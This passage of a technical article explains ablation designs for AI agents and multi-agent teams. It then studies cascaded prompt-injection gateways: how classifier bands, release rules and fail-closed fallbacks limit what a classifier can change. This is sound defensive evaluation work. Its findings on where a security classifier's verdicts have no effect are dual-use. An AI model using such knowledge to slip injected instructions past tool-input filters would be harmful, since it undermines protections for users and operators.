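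Those four figures don't show much interaction between memory and reasoning method. The better memory added 22.13 for one reasoning method and 20.60 for the other, a difference of only 1.53. Chen and colleagues argue that the compatibility of modules determines performance more than the strength of each one, but the case for interaction depends on agents that used chain-of-thought reasoning, for which the gains from better memory were weaker and less consistent.

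### Whether stronger models remove the problem

The researchers tested eight of the combinations on a more capable model, Claude Haiku 4.5, with 100 HotpotQA questions and one seed. Tools alone scored 0.396 and the full agent scored 0.398. They suggest that unnecessary components do less harm as models improve, because the best subset outscored the full agent by 32% with the 8B model, 19% with the 70B model and almost nothing with Haiku.

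That trend is based on three models, and the 70B gap isn't significant. The Haiku results are also inconsistent. The paper reports that every combination of one to five components scored between 0.395 and 0.398, but also that adding memory to planning, tools and structured reasoning lowered the score by 5%, which is more than that range allows. Haiku's scores were also below the 0.441 that the 70B model reached with tools and reflection. Something other than the model's ability, perhaps the four-step limit or the scoring of long answers, may have kept all of Haiku's scores close together.

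On another benchmark, agent design made a large difference to the same model's accuracy. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three designs on five models: a ReAct loop, a planner that hands its plan to an executor, and a team of planner, actor and rater. Haiku's accuracy varied by 23 points between designs on GAIA's easiest tasks, where the planner-executor design solved only 22.6%, and by 20 points on the next level. The planner-executor agent did clearly worse than both the ReAct agent, which had somewhat different tools, and the team, which had the same tools.

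Starace predicted that more capable models would depend less on the design. After excluding runs affected by a software fault, this held for the three Anthropic models on the easiest tasks, where the gap fell from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus 4.7. On the harder tasks, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, so Opus 4.7, the most capable, had the largest. *It's Not the Capability* (2026) also found no steady decline in dependence as capability rose, across 432 runs. Its frontier chat model did better with a light harness and its frontier reasoning model with a strict one, while a two-billion-parameter model was about equally stable with either.

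## Choosing which combinations to test

*More Is Not Always Better* tested all 32 on/off combinations of five components, and each additional component doubles that number. Developers with eight stages, or with tasks that cost several dollars each, usually have to choose which combinations to run.

| Design | Variants for k stages | Five stages | Eight stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | k + 1 | 6 | 9 |
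| All single and pair removals | 1 + k + k(k − 1)/2 | 16 | 37 |
| Full factorial | 2^k | 32 | 256 |

Leave-one-out ablation can't detect interactions between stages. Also removing every pair of stages can reveal that two filters are redundant with each other, but not that three are identical. Adding pairs still leaves small systems untested. With eight stages, all 37 variants have at least six stages on. A full factorial design tests every combination, so it measures interactions among any number of stages and includes every smaller system.

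With three stages, a full factorial design needs only eight variants. *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (2026) uses one for an agent that translates mathematics into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. The three components are a specialized translation model, feedback from the Lean compiler, and search. The variant with no tools is a single call to the model, on the grounds that an agent loop without tools is equivalent. If the loop alone improves the answers, the measured benefit of the tools relative to that variant will include the loop's contribution.

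### Every run counts toward every effect

In a leave-one-out ablation, the runs that omit a stage, such as planning, help estimate only that stage's effect. In a full factorial design, each stage is on in half of the variants and off in the other half. The main effect of a stage is the average score with it on minus the average score with it off, so every run contributes to every main effect.

A factorial design estimates each stage's effect more precisely than leave-one-out ablation does with the same number of runs. Suppose developers do N runs, each on a separate task, and the outcome of a run has variance σ². The factorial design estimates a main effect by comparing N/2 runs with the other N/2, so the estimate has variance 4σ²/N. Leave-one-out ablation of k stages divides the runs equally among k + 1 variants, so each estimate has variance 2(k + 1)σ²/N. With five stages that is 12σ²/N,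 three times as much. Watkins and Newbold report that a factorial trial of seven treatment components for depression needed 632 participants to have 80% power to detect a small effect of each component. Seven separate trials of that size would need 4,424.

Factorial designs also estimate interactions more precisely. With five stages, developers could use 16 variants to test either the full policy and all single and pair removals, or a well-chosen half of the full factorial. With 500 separate tasks per variant and a success rate near 50%, the standard error is 3.2 points for a leave-one-out effect and 1.1 points for a main effect in the half factorial. For a pairwise interaction, it is 4.5 points with the removals and 2.2 points with the half factorial. *On the variability of generative artificial intelligence methods in conceptual modeling* recommends factorial designs for testing the optional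 parts of a prompt, partly because they need fewer runs. They do need fewer total runs for a given precision, but developers have to build more variants than for leave-one-out ablation.

The two designs also measure different effects. In the invented three-stage agent, the main effects of retrieval, planning and checking are 25, 11 and 1 points, while their leave-one-out effects are 22, 7 and 2 points. The main effects equal the Shapley values here because the agent has no three-way joint term. A developer deciding whether to delete checking from the finished agent needs its leave-one-out effect, because its main effect is an average that includes agents with no documents to check against.

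### Running part of a factorial

A fractional factorial design tests a planned subset of the combinations, but this causes aliasing, where two effects share a single estimate. Suppose the developers of the invented agent test only four of the eight combinations. Checking alone scores 25%, the other two stages alone score 53% and 40%, and all three together score 62%. The average score is 43.5% with checking and 46.5% without it, so checking appears to lower the score by three points, although its true main effect is +1 point. In these four variants, checking is on exactly when retrieval and planning are both on or both off, so the estimate for checking also includes the overlap between retrieval and planning.

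Four stages in eight runs avoid this particular problem. Rocke (2025), in *Fractional Factorial Designs*, illustrates the design with a chemical product whose stability may depend on temperature and three concentrations. Call the factors A, B, C and D, and code each as +1 or −1. The experimenter runs all eight combinations of A, B and C, and sets D to their product:

D = ABC.

For stages that are on or off, D is on when one or all three of the others are on. Since any factor multiplied by itself is 1, multiplying both sides of D = ABC by C gives CD = AB. Similarly, BD = AC and AD = BC. The two interactions in each pair share one estimate, and more runs of the same eight variants can't separate them. The rule also gives A = BCD, so each main effect shares its estimate with a three-way interaction but not with any pairwise one. The eight scores yield an overall average, four main effects and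 three estimates that each combine two pairwise interactions.

### Adapters for scientific simulators

*Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used this design to test four additions to a coding agent that writes input files for simulators. Retrieval searches the simulator's documentation by meaning. The stop hook checks the files whenever the agent tries to finish and returns any errors for repair. The validator is a similar check that the agent can call while it works. Memory is a short list of the simulator's vocabulary that stays in the prompt permanently.

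The main simulator was GEOS, which models underground processes such as carbon storage. The researchers ran 17 tasks three times each and scored from 0 to 1 how closely each set of files matched a reference. They also ran 30 tasks once each on OpenFOAM, a fluid dynamics simulator, using a different score with the same range.

| Components on | GEOS | OpenFOAM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.910 | 0.681 |
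| Retrieval, stop hook | 0.857 | 0.870 |
| Retrieval, validator | 0.893 | 0.685 |
| Retrieval, memory | 0.885 | 0.689 |
| Stop hook, validator | 0.917 | 0.866 |
| Stop hook, memory | 0.919 | 0.835 |
| Validator, memory | 0.921 | 0.697 |
| All four | 0.885 | 0.854 |

On GEOS, retrieval lowered the score by 0.037 on average. The other main effects were +0.011 for the validator, +0.008 for memory and −0.008 for the stop hook, all of which could be noise. On OpenFOAM, the stop hook raised the score by 0.168, and no other main effect exceeded 0.007 in either direction.

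The researchers chose a factorial design because removing single components would not show whether, for example, retrieval and the stop hook help only in combination. But the subset of combinations they tested can't isolate that interaction either. On GEOS, the four variants with retrieval and the stop hook both on or both off scored 0.010 lower on average than the four with only one on. In the first group, the validator and memory are also both on or both off, so the difference could come from either pair's interaction. It is about as large as the validator's main effect.

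The fraction also contains none of the leave-one-out variants, because its variants have zero, two or four components on, and removing one component from the full adapter leaves three. Ho and colleagues separately ran the version without retrieval, which scored 0.911 on GEOS and 0.847 on OpenFOAM. Retrieval's leave-one-out effects are therefore −0.026 and +0.007. The table doesn't give leave-one-out effects for the other components.

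The stop hook's gain on OpenFOAM must have come from what the files contained, which the hook checks, because every variant, including the bare agent, produced all the required files for all 30 tasks. Ho and colleagues conclude that the hook helps by preventing incomplete output, but that can't explain this gain if "incomplete" means missing files. On ten harder GEOS tasks, the bare agent scored 0.720, with a standard deviation of 0.081 between runs, mainly because of one unreadable file. Adding the validator and memory without the hook raised the score to 0.768 and cut the standard deviation to 0.005. The stop hook and validator together scored 0.781, so the hook isn't clearly the dominant component on these tasks.

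The results for LAMMPS, which simulates molecules, show why a fraction of the combinations has to be balanced. The researchers ran only six combinations for each of two models. For the weaker model, DeepSeek v4-flash, they report a main effect of +2.13 for memory on a 10-point scale. But memory was on in every variant except the bare agent, so this figure is the average gain of all five adapters over no adapter. They report +0.91 for the stop hook, yet the only two variants that differ just in the hook scored 6.89 without it and 6.67 with it. The hook appears useful because most of the variants that have it also have other components that the bare agent lacks.

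### What a half of 32 combinations leaves out

With five stages, a half fraction of 16 variants can separate all the pairwise interactions from one another. However, it can't separate each pairwise interaction from a corresponding three-way interaction, or each main effect from a four-way interaction. Health researchers often accept this limitation. *Multiphase optimization of a multicomponent intervention for informal dementia caregivers* plans such a trial, with each component given to half of the 16 groups. *Using the multiphase optimization strategy (MOST) to optimize an HIV care continuum* justifies the same choice by stating that its theoretical model contains no sizeable three-way or four-way interactions. *A randomised fractional factorial screening experiment to predict effective features* relies on the more general assumption that main effects and low-order interactions usually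 dominate a system, known as sparsity of effects.

Developers of AI systems seldom have a theory that rules out larger interactions. In *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, Sengupta (2026) tested five changes to the design and training of a small language model in 16 combinations, each with two random seeds. One change was a gate on the output of the model's attention layers, offset by making other layers narrower. Adding the gate alone to the baseline lowered the loss, a measure of prediction error, by 0.019. Averaged over the 16 combinations, the gate raised the loss by 0.0018, which was within noise. Sengupta warns that this average doesn't justify removing the gate from the model with all five changes, because the 16 combinations don't include that model without the gate.

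The baseline was also outside the fraction, so it can be used to check the assumption. A model with only main effects and pairwise interactions, fitted to the 16 losses from the first seed, predicts that adding the gate to the baseline would raise the loss by about 0.001. The actual result differs from that prediction by 0.020, whereas run-to-run noise would typically cause an error of about 0.005. Interactions among three or more components therefore probably matter, although the gap could be the sum of many small ones. A second seed can't distinguish them, because it repeats the same 16 combinations.

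Fractional designs can also handle more stages and more than two options per stage. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), the researchers planned to test 242 configurations of a retrieval system with eight design choices, but completed only 167 because of database problems and limits on access to the language model. They could still estimate all 28 pairwise interactions, though with less statistical power and without one of the planned options.

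### Leave-one-out against every combination of agents

Testing only some combinations may be good enough if it ranks the components in the same order as testing all of them. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agents That Matter* on teams of four or five specialized agents, all using GPT-5.4. They ran every combination of agents to calculate Shapley values and compared these with leave-one-out scores.

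The teams worked on four benchmarks. PlanCraft sets crafting tasks based on Minecraft, WorkBench sets office tasks, BrowseComp-Plus asks research questions about a fixed collection of documents, and LiveCodeBench sets programming problems. Each team had four communication structures:

- independent: each agent attempts the whole task alone, and the system returns the first success;
- decentralized: the agents share their findings with one another;
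- centralized: an additional agent, the orchestrator, assigns the work and combines the results;
- hybrid: the agents have an orchestrator and also share findings directly.

The researchers assessed an agent's effect on its team in four ways. They removed the agent, asked an LLM judge to estimate how the team would do without it, replaced its model with GPT-OSS-120B, or gave it an automatically optimized prompt. For each benchmark, they measured the effects on 100 tasks, then used 200 others to test what happened when they acted on the rankings.

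Their sign convention for removal is the opposite of the usual one. A score is the change in performance that the intervention causes, so a positive removal score means the team does better without the agent. The agents at the top of a removal ranking are therefore the ones the team can most easily do without.

The average rank correlation between leave-one-out scores and Shapley values was 0.82 for removal, 0.77 for prompt optimization, 0.70 for the judge and 0.66 for model replacement (0.63 in one passage of the appendix). Each correlation covers only four to six agents. With five, swapping two adjacent agents in the ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.9.

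Leave-one-out used 2.2 to 11.9 times fewer tokens than testing every combination, which the Shapley values require. The largest saving was for model replacement on WorkBench, and for removal the range was only 2.2 to 3.3. With five agents, leave-one-out needs six variants and the Shapley values need 31, but many of the 31 are small teams, which use fewer tokens. On BrowseComp-Plus, one round of removals across the four structures cost $1,857 with leave-one-out and $4,165 with every combination.

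### Why an indispensable agent raises the agreement

On LiveCodeBench, only the coder agent can edit the solution, so every team without it scores zero. Under both methods, removing the coder therefore lowers the score the most. The coder's presence also makes the two methods' rankings of the other agents more similar.

Suppose a team of five scores zero without one particular agent. In the Shapley calculation, any other agent can earn credit only in orders where the indispensable agent has already joined. This is always the case for an agent that joins last, but only a quarter of the time for one that joins second. The leave-one-out comparison, where everyone else is present, therefore gets 40% of the weight across those orders, compared with 25% if the indispensable agent were on the team from the start. When Lu and colleagues recalculated the Shapley values with the indispensable agent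 always present, the correlation for the remaining agents fell by 0.113 on average.

Agreement was much worse when agents could replace each other. Two of the five WorkBench agents had the same role, handling customer records and email, and adding the second brought no gain. The correlation for removal was 0.50 in the independent structure and 0.10 in the decentralized one, but 0.90 in the centralized one, where the team also depended on an orchestrator. The duplicated role explains why two agents had leave-one-out scores near zero, but most of the other agents also scored near zero. In teams built on another model, the researchers found that the full team had reached a ceiling, so individual contributions were hard to distinguish. Chance probably decided much of the ranking in such cases.

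Leave-one-out can still help developers choose which agent to delete, even when it correlates poorly with the Shapley value. Averaged over all combinations, removing an agent hurt performance in 91% of cases. Yet when the researchers removed the agent that leave-one-out ranked as most expendable, success on the separate tasks stayed the same or improved in 12 of 16 settings. The Shapley value includes small teams, where almost any agent helps, but developers usually delete an agent from the full team.

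The researchers also changed agents one after another in the order of each ranking, and averaged success over all the steps. Leave-one-out's average was only 0.004 worse than Shapley's, and a typical average was 0.38. This comparison somewhat understates the gap, because the first step changes no agents and the last changes all of them, so those two steps are the same for every ranking.

### Asking a judge instead of removing the agent

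On PlanCraft, leave-one-out scores cost about $3 to estimate with an LLM judge and $213 to measure by actually running the removals. But the judges' predictions were wrong in 30% to 52% of individual cases, mostly because they predicted success for teams that failed. In the centralized structure, all four judges' estimates were further from the true scores than if they had guessed the average every time.

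The judges ranked the combinations in that structure better, with correlations of 0.67 to 0.80. Repeating the real removals gave correlations of 0.76 to 0.86. But on BrowseComp-Plus, the judges ranked combinations of independent agents in nearly reverse order, with correlations around −0.75. Those teams succeeded only 4% of the time even when complete, so there was little difference to predict. The judges were most accurate for independent teams on LiveCodeBench, probably because a team without a coder obviously can't write code. More capable judges were not consistently better, and neither detailed grading rubrics nor repeated judgments solved the problem.

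### Importance is not room for improvement

Removal scores were a weaker guide to which prompts to optimize than the gains from installing optimized prompts. CG-OPO, an earlier method, chooses the agent partly by Shapley values for removal. With one optimized prompt, teams chosen this way solved 44.2% of tasks on average. Ranking agents by the gain from installing each optimized prompt alone gave an average of 48.0%. Shapley values for installing the prompts gave 49.1%, but took almost five times as many tokens to calculate.

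The LiveCodeBench coder shows why the rankings differ. In the independent and decentralized structures, removing it lowered success by 62 to 64 points in the Shapley calculation, while optimizing its prompt added only two or three. Removing the orchestrator was always harmful, but the weaker model could usually fill the role, and swapping it in changed the score by no more than four points in either direction.

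Ranking agents by the gain from a new prompt helps decide which prompts to install, but it doesn't save the work of writing the others, because the researchers optimized all the prompts together before measuring the effect of each. Installing fewer prompts can still improve results. On PlanCraft, the success rate was 44.2% with the best three optimized prompts and 41.5% with all of them, which also used more tokens.

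The choice of metric can change which agents appear most important. When Lu and colleagues replaced the model behind each agent in MDTeamGPT, a medical consultation system, the ranking of agents by diagnostic accuracy was almost the reverse of the ranking by performance on medical ethics questions. Replacing the specialist's model slightly lowered accuracy but raised the ethics score by 0.06. Replacing the safety reviewer's model lowered accuracy by 0.010 and the ethics score by 0.08. The accuracy ranking may not be reliable, because a difference of 0.010 is one question out of 100.

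The ethics ranking was more useful. Replacing the models behind the specialist, the triage agent and the agent that reviews the doctors' reasoning raised the ethics score by four points without lowering accuracy. Removing three agents, chosen by a ranking on the same ethics questions, lowered the ethics score by 4.6 points. Even a reliable ranking of which agents to replace would have been a poor guide to which to remove, and vice versa.

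### When to remove stages together

Leave-one-out ablation is enough to decide whether to delete one stage and keep the rest. It can also identify a stage the system can't work without, but a high correlation caused by such a stage doesn't show that the other stages are ranked correctly.

A developer who wants to delete several stages should remove them all at once and compare the result with the full system. This takes one extra variant, and the total loss is about as easy to measure as a single leave-one-out effect. The developer doesn't need to estimate the interactions separately. If the loss is too large, the developer can restore half of the removed stages and test again.

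Stages that may do the same job also need to be removed together in a test, even if nobody plans to delete them. On WorkBench, one variant without either of the agents that handle customer records would have shown whether the team needed that function. If three classifiers might catch the same attacks, the developer should test removing all three at once. Testing every pair makes sense only if there are few stages, no good reason to suspect particular pairs, and enough tasks to detect an interaction of the expected size.

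A factorial design is more suitable when the developer hasn't yet decided which stages to include. If testing every combination would take too many runs, the developer can test a balanced fraction of them to find promising ones. The developer should then run the chosen combination and its leave-one-out variants on new tasks, because the fraction may not have included any of them.

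## Security filters that pass only some inputs onward

In many security gateways, later stages receive only the inputs that earlier stages left undecided. A fast filter allows requests that look harmless, blocks obvious attacks, and forwards the rest to a slower, more capable classifier. An experimenter who removes the classifier must decide what happens to the requests it would have received, and that decision can affect the result more than the classifier does.

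*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple cascade with two thresholds. The first stage is a probe, a small classifier that reads the internal activations of the language model it protects and scores each prompt. The cascade accepts prompts that score at or below the lower threshold and flags those at or above the upper one. A second language model judges only the prompts in between. On requests for help with cyberattacks, a cascade that sent 8% of prompts to this second model made fewer errors than either the probe or the second model alone, although the margins of error were wide.

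The second model makes the final decision in that cascade, but a gateway can also restrict what its classifier may decide. A fail-closed gateway blocks any input that remains undecided, while a fail-open one lets it through. A cautious gateway may also keep blocking an input that the classifier labels harmless, unless further conditions are met.

In *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) examined what ablation measures in BARBICAN, a fail-closed gateway. It screens what passes between a language model and its external tools for prompt injection, text that tries to make the model follow an attacker's instructions. They developed BARBICAN in their own group, so they could switch any part of it and record every decision. They ran it on 25,000 prompts, half of them attacks.

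### Four operations on one stage

The study compares deletion and constant substitution with two other operations that researchers also report as ablation. Constant substitution here sets every verdict to the same value, either "malicious" or "benign". Repair corrects a fault in the stage and changes nothing else. Transplant replaces the stage's classifier with a different one that has been tested independently.

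Deleting a classifier from a routed cascade also disables the rule that selects its inputs, and may change how the gateway treats those inputs afterward. Constant substitution replaces the classifier's verdicts with a fixed one and leaves the selection and gateway rules in place, so any change in the results comes from the verdicts alone. Repair and transplant experiments test whether improving the classifier improves the whole system.

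### The most that a verdict can change

Call the inputs that reach the classifier its band, B. Four steps lead to a limit on the classifier's influence.

1. The classifier judges only the inputs in B, so its verdicts can't change any other decision.
2. If it answers "malicious", the gateway blocks the input.
3. If it answers "benign", the gateway releases the input only if a release rule allows this. Let A be the set of inputs in B that the rule would release.
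4. The gateway blocks every other input in B whatever the verdict. Changing the verdicts, even all of them, therefore changes at most |A| decisions, where |A| is the number of inputs in A.

A similar argument limits the number of correct decisions. A classifier that always answers "malicious" blocks all of A, correctly for the attacks and wrongly for the benign inputs. Any other classifier releases some of A, gaining a correct decision for each benign input released and losing one for each attack, so it can gain at most the number of benign inputs in A. By the same reasoning, its gain over a classifier that always answers "benign" can't exceed the number of attacks in A. Its gain over the better of these two constants therefore can't exceed the smaller of the two numbers.

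Suppose a classifier receives 900 attacks and 100 benign requests, and the release rule would let through 45 of the attacks and 15 of the benign requests. With a perfect classifier, the policy would make 15 more correct decisions than with one that always outputs "malicious". The release rule would still block the other 85 benign requests, however accurate the classifier was.

The limit holds under three assumptions. The release rule may use the classifier's verdict but not its confidence, the classifier must not affect inputs outside its band, and the decision on one input must not affect how the gateway treats later ones. BARBICAN violates the last assumption through a rule about each user's reputation, but that rule changed at most one decision in any run on the classifier. The limit is also specific to the test inputs and the other stages used, because both affect which inputs are in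 A.

### BARBICAN's classifier

BARBICAN's documentation describes four tiers. The first looks for suspicious patterns in the text, and the second compares its meaning with known categories of attack. A calibration tier sets two thresholds, and inputs that score between them go to the arbitrator, a small neural classifier.

When the researchers recorded every step, they found several parts that the documentation doesn't mention. A memory of 118 stored patterns blocked 2,132 prompts outright, five handwritten rules sent prompts to the arbitrator, and a late check blocked prompts that earlier stages had allowed. The calibration tier was described as adaptive but used fixed thresholds.

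The complete gateway blocked 80.67% of the attacks (its recall) and 4.16% of the benign prompts (its false positive rate). These figures are weak evidence of its performance elsewhere, because the project's own generator produced 20,519 of the 25,000 prompts. On a separate set of 900 attacks and 1,103 benign inputs from public collections, BARBICAN blocked 31.2% of the attacks and 18.0% of the benign inputs. The limit on the classifier's influence follows from the gateway's rules, so it holds even if the prompts are unrealistic, but the sizes of the effects below depend on the prompts used.

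The arbitrator received 7,453 of the 25,000 prompts, and 96.8% of those were attacks. Among the other prompts, only 30.1% were attacks. The earlier tiers had therefore done most of the sorting, and just 237 benign prompts reached the arbitrator. It labeled 6,111 of the 7,453 prompts malicious and 1,342 benign. The gateway released only 12 of the 1,342, all of them attacks.

### Three results from deleting the same classifier

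| Change to the arbitrator | Decisions changed | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 80.67% |
| Deleted, with its inputs marked as allowed | 674 | 75.29% |
| Deleted, with its inputs left undecided | 135 | not given |
| Deleted, with the gateway's own fallback | 12 | 80.77% |
| Always "malicious" | 12 | 80.77% |
| Always "benign" | 140 | 79.55% |

The largest figure comes from fail-open deletion. The 7,453 prompts were marked as allowed, so the rule for blocking undecided inputs no longer applied to them. The late check blocked 6,767 of them again, which left 686. The normal gateway had already released 12 of these, so 674 decisions changed, 673 of them for the worse. A conventional ablation table would show the arbitrator contributing more than five points of recall.

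Leaving the prompts undecided changed 135 decisions. The gateway blocks most undecided prompts, but one of its release rules lets a few through when there is no verdict. The gateway's own fallback handles a missing arbitrator the same way as a "malicious" verdict. With this fallback, the gateway blocked the 12 attacks that the arbitrator had released, so its performance improved slightly.

The deletion method can therefore reverse the sign of the leave-one-out effect. Measured by accuracy over all 25,000 prompts, the effect is +2.7 points with fail-open deletion and −0.05 points with the fallback.

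Constant substitution leaves less room for choice. Always answering "benign" released 152 prompts, the 12 from before and 140 more. These 152 prompts form the set A, so no verdicts could have changed more decisions than that. All of them were attacks, so even a perfect classifier could not have beaten one that always answers "malicious". If the release rule had admitted every prompt in the band, a perfect classifier could have gained 237 decisions.

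This follows from BARBICAN's cautious release rules and would hold even if the arbitrator were excellent. Such rules can be reasonable for a gateway that protects tools, but they mean the operator pays for a classifier whose correct "benign" verdicts have no effect.

### A repaired classifier and a stronger one

A setting meant for another family of models garbled the arbitrator's input, turning one 29-token text into 51 tokens and inserting unknown-word markers between the words. Correcting the setting raised the arbitrator's AUC from 0.392 to 0.855. AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random attack higher than a random benign input, so 0.5 is chance.

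Yet repairing the arbitrator lowered the gateway's recall from 80.67% to 80.34% and left its false positive rate unchanged. The repaired arbitrator returned "benign" 2,747 times, about twice as often as before. About 93% of these verdicts were wrong, because almost every prompt it received was an attack. The gateway released 53 of the prompts, up from 12, and all 53 were attacks. It still blocked the roughly 180 benign prompts that the arbitrator had classified correctly.

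Replacing the arbitrator with a stronger classifier also made little difference. The researchers tested Prompt Guard 2, a public classifier, on a second computer where the unmodified gateway gave almost identical results. On the prompts that reached it, Prompt Guard 2 had an AUC of 0.916, compared with 0.368 for the original arbitrator. It correctly classified 202 prompts as benign, but the gateway released none of them. The researchers then put it in the second tier, which helps decide what the arbitrator receives, and finally in both positions.

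| Position of Prompt Guard 2 | Decisions changed | For the better | For the worse | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrator | 16 | 12 | 4 | 8 |
| Second tier | 1,015 | 577 | 438 | 139 |
| Both | 1,706 | 587 | 1,119 | −532 |

In the second tier, Prompt Guard 2 raised recall to 81.31% and lowered the false positive rate to 3.69%. It also raised recall on the public prompts from 31.2% to 45.4%. The classifier was the same in both positions, so its greater influence came from being upstream.

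The last row shows a strong interaction of −532 − 8 − 139 = −679 decisions, or −2.7 points of accuracy. The second tier's scores also affect a release rule that had never applied until the scores changed. It then let through 735 of the arbitrator's "benign" verdicts, mostly on prompts that were attacks. The set A had grown, so the arbitrator could now lower accuracy. A limit measured with one upstream stage therefore needs measuring again after that stage changes.

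On the public prompts, the band was more evenly mixed, and attacks made up 43.65% of the 323 inputs that reached the arbitrator. Prompt Guard 2 correctly labeled 114 of the benign inputs, but the gateway still released none. Even when the band is balanced, the release rule can keep a classifier's answers from affecting the outcome. Used alone, without BARBICAN, Prompt Guard 2 blocked 78.2% of the attacks in this set, with a slightly lower false positive rate than the gateway's.

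*Escalate or Close* (2026) gives an independent example, from web request filtering, of an early stage affecting later results. It tested different first-stage models that need little compute, each forwarding the most suspicious 20% of traffic to the same second classifier. For one family of attacks absent from the training data, the cascade escalated 19% of the requests when the first stage was a simple text model and 79% when it was a larger neural model. The second classifier alone escalated 99%. In an evaluation of the whole cascade, the weaker first stage would have made the second classifier look poor by withholding attacks it could have caught. These figures come from one training run.

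### When the doubtful inputs are evenly mixed

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş also simulated a cascade of two public classifiers on the same 25,000 prompts. Prompt Guard 2 blocked prompts with high scores, allowed those with low scores, and forwarded 3,541 to Llama Guard 3. Attacks made up 47.75% of the forwarded prompts. A "benign" verdict could release 2,009 of them, of which 1,231 were benign.

| Change to Llama Guard 3 | Decisions changed | Net loss of correct decisions |
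|---|---|---|
| Deleted, with its inputs allowed | 2,253 | 813 |
| Deleted, with its inputs blocked (same as always "malicious") | 1,288 | 972 |
| Always "benign" | 721 | 519 |

Here deletion and substitution both show that the classifier is useful, and they give similar estimates. Set A contains 1,231 benign prompts and 778 attacks, so no classifier could beat the better constant by more than 778 decisions. Llama Guard 3 beat it by 519, about two-thirds of the maximum. Its AUC on the band was 0.913.

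That result doesn't carry over to the public prompts. Llama Guard 3 was in a position where quality mattered, but it performed poorly on these prompts, with an AUC of only 0.560 on its band. Always answering "benign" would have given 11 more correct decisions out of 2,003.

The researchers varied the band to see how a classifier's contribution depends on the share of attacks. They took groups of 3,000 prompts with neighboring scores from Prompt Guard 2 and tried release rules that admitted 10%, 50% or all of each group. When about half of the prompts were attacks and the rule admitted the whole group, Llama Guard 3, with its threshold adjusted to the group, achieved 70% of the largest possible gain over the better constant decision. A much weaker classifier gained almost nothing. When at least 97% of the prompts were attacks, no classifier could gain more than 80 decisions out of 3,000.

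A good classifier can do harm in such a band if it keeps a threshold chosen for ordinary traffic. For example, if the band contains 970 attacks and 30 benign inputs, and the classifier judges 90% of each group correctly, a gateway that acts on every verdict releases 27 benign inputs and 97 attacks. Blocking everything would give 70 more correct decisions. In the simulation, Llama Guard 3 with its general threshold did worse than blocking everything once attacks made up more than 74% to 88% of the band, depending on the release rule. Adjusting the threshold removes this loss but requires labeled examples from the band.

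The release rule largely determined how far deletion differed from substitution. Fail-open deletion changed more than nine times as many decisions as substitution when the rule admitted a tenth of the band, but fewer when it admitted the whole band. The evidence about balanced bands comes only from the original prompts, most of which the project generated. No group among the 6,484 prompts from elsewhere was evenly mixed, although the results for bands made up mostly of attacks were similar.

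The choice of classifier had a large effect in *MCP-Guard* (Xing, Qi and colleagues, 2025), a defense with a less restrictive last stage. The paper tested eight language models as the last stage, each behind the same two early stages. If the model answers "safe" or "unsafe", that answer is final, and if it is unsure, the second stage decides. Accuracy ranged from 74.74% to 96.11% depending on the model. The two early stages alone reached 95.92%, so six models made the defense less accurate, and the other two improved it by no more than 0.2 points. All eight models raised recall, but most caused many false alarms.

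A model's accuracy on its own didn't reliably predict its value in this position. Llama3:8B ranked fifth of the eight models when used alone, with 75.40% accuracy, but the complete defense was most accurate when it used Llama3:8B. Xing and colleagues don't report what share of the inputs reaching the last stage were attacks. That share might have helped explain the change in ranking.

### A check for each new version

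Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş turned constant substitution into an automated four-step check for continuous integration, in which software runs a set of tests whenever developers change the code. The idea comes from mutation analysis, where testers put deliberate faults into a program to see whether their tests detect them. In this check, the faults are constant or random verdicts.

1. Run the gateway normally, then run it with every verdict fixed at "benign". The inputs from the band that the second run releases form the set A.
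2. Calculate the result of always answering "malicious" by blocking the whole band. This needs no further run.
3. Use McNemar's test, which compares two versions on the same inputs, to check whether the real classifier does significantly better than each constant.
4. If A contains at least 25 benign inputs, compare the classifier with 100 sets of random verdicts that have the same share of "malicious" answers. At least 95 sets should do significantly worse, and no more than five should do significantly better.

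The new version fails if the classifier fails any of these tests, unless the developers have declared the stage redundant. Failure can mean that the verdicts have too little effect on the output, that the classifier is no better than chance, or that the benchmark is too small to show a real benefit. The number of benign inputs in A and the classifier's AUC on its band help tell these causes apart. In the simulations, whenever most sets of random verdicts survived the test, either A had fewer than 100 benign inputs or the AUC was below 0.7.

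To test which faults the check detects, the researchers introduced four faults into the cascade of public classifiers, in 42 configurations that they had not used to tune the check. They compared it with two simpler methods. One looks for a significant drop in the whole system's correct decisions, and the other monitors the classifier's AUC on its band.

| Fault | Substitution check | Drop in system performance | AUC monitor |
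|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's scores reversed | 31 | 31 | 36 |
| Noise added to its scores | 29 | 32 | 36 |
| Release rule never releases anything | 42 | 20 | 0 |
| Classifier's threshold moved | 8 | 15 | 0 |

Each number is the count of configurations, out of 42, in which the method detected the fault. The substitution check always detected when the release rule stopped working. The AUC monitor can't detect this fault because the classifier hasn't changed, but it was better at finding faults in the classifier. A moved threshold often left the classifier better than both constants, so the substitution check missed the fault even when the system had become significantly worse.

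The researchers report no false alarms, but they count a warning as false only when the healthy classifier significantly beats both constants, which it did in 17 of the 42 configurations. In the other 25, the check flagged the healthy classifier as well. Those warnings may be justified, since the classifier had no demonstrable benefit there, but developers who add the check to a similar gateway will probably see them often.

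The check flagged all six versions tested from BARBICAN's history. In the early versions, the memory of known attacks still contained prompts from the benchmark, and the arbitrator's set A included 3,309 benign prompts. Even before the tokenizer fault, the arbitrator was not significantly better than always answering "benign". After the developers cleaned the memory, A contained no benign prompts, and the check reported in every later version that the verdicts couldn't improve the output. The AUC monitor identified the three versions with the tokenizer fault more clearly than the check did. All six runs used the same arbitrator model because the repository didn't contain earlier models.

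### What published defenses report

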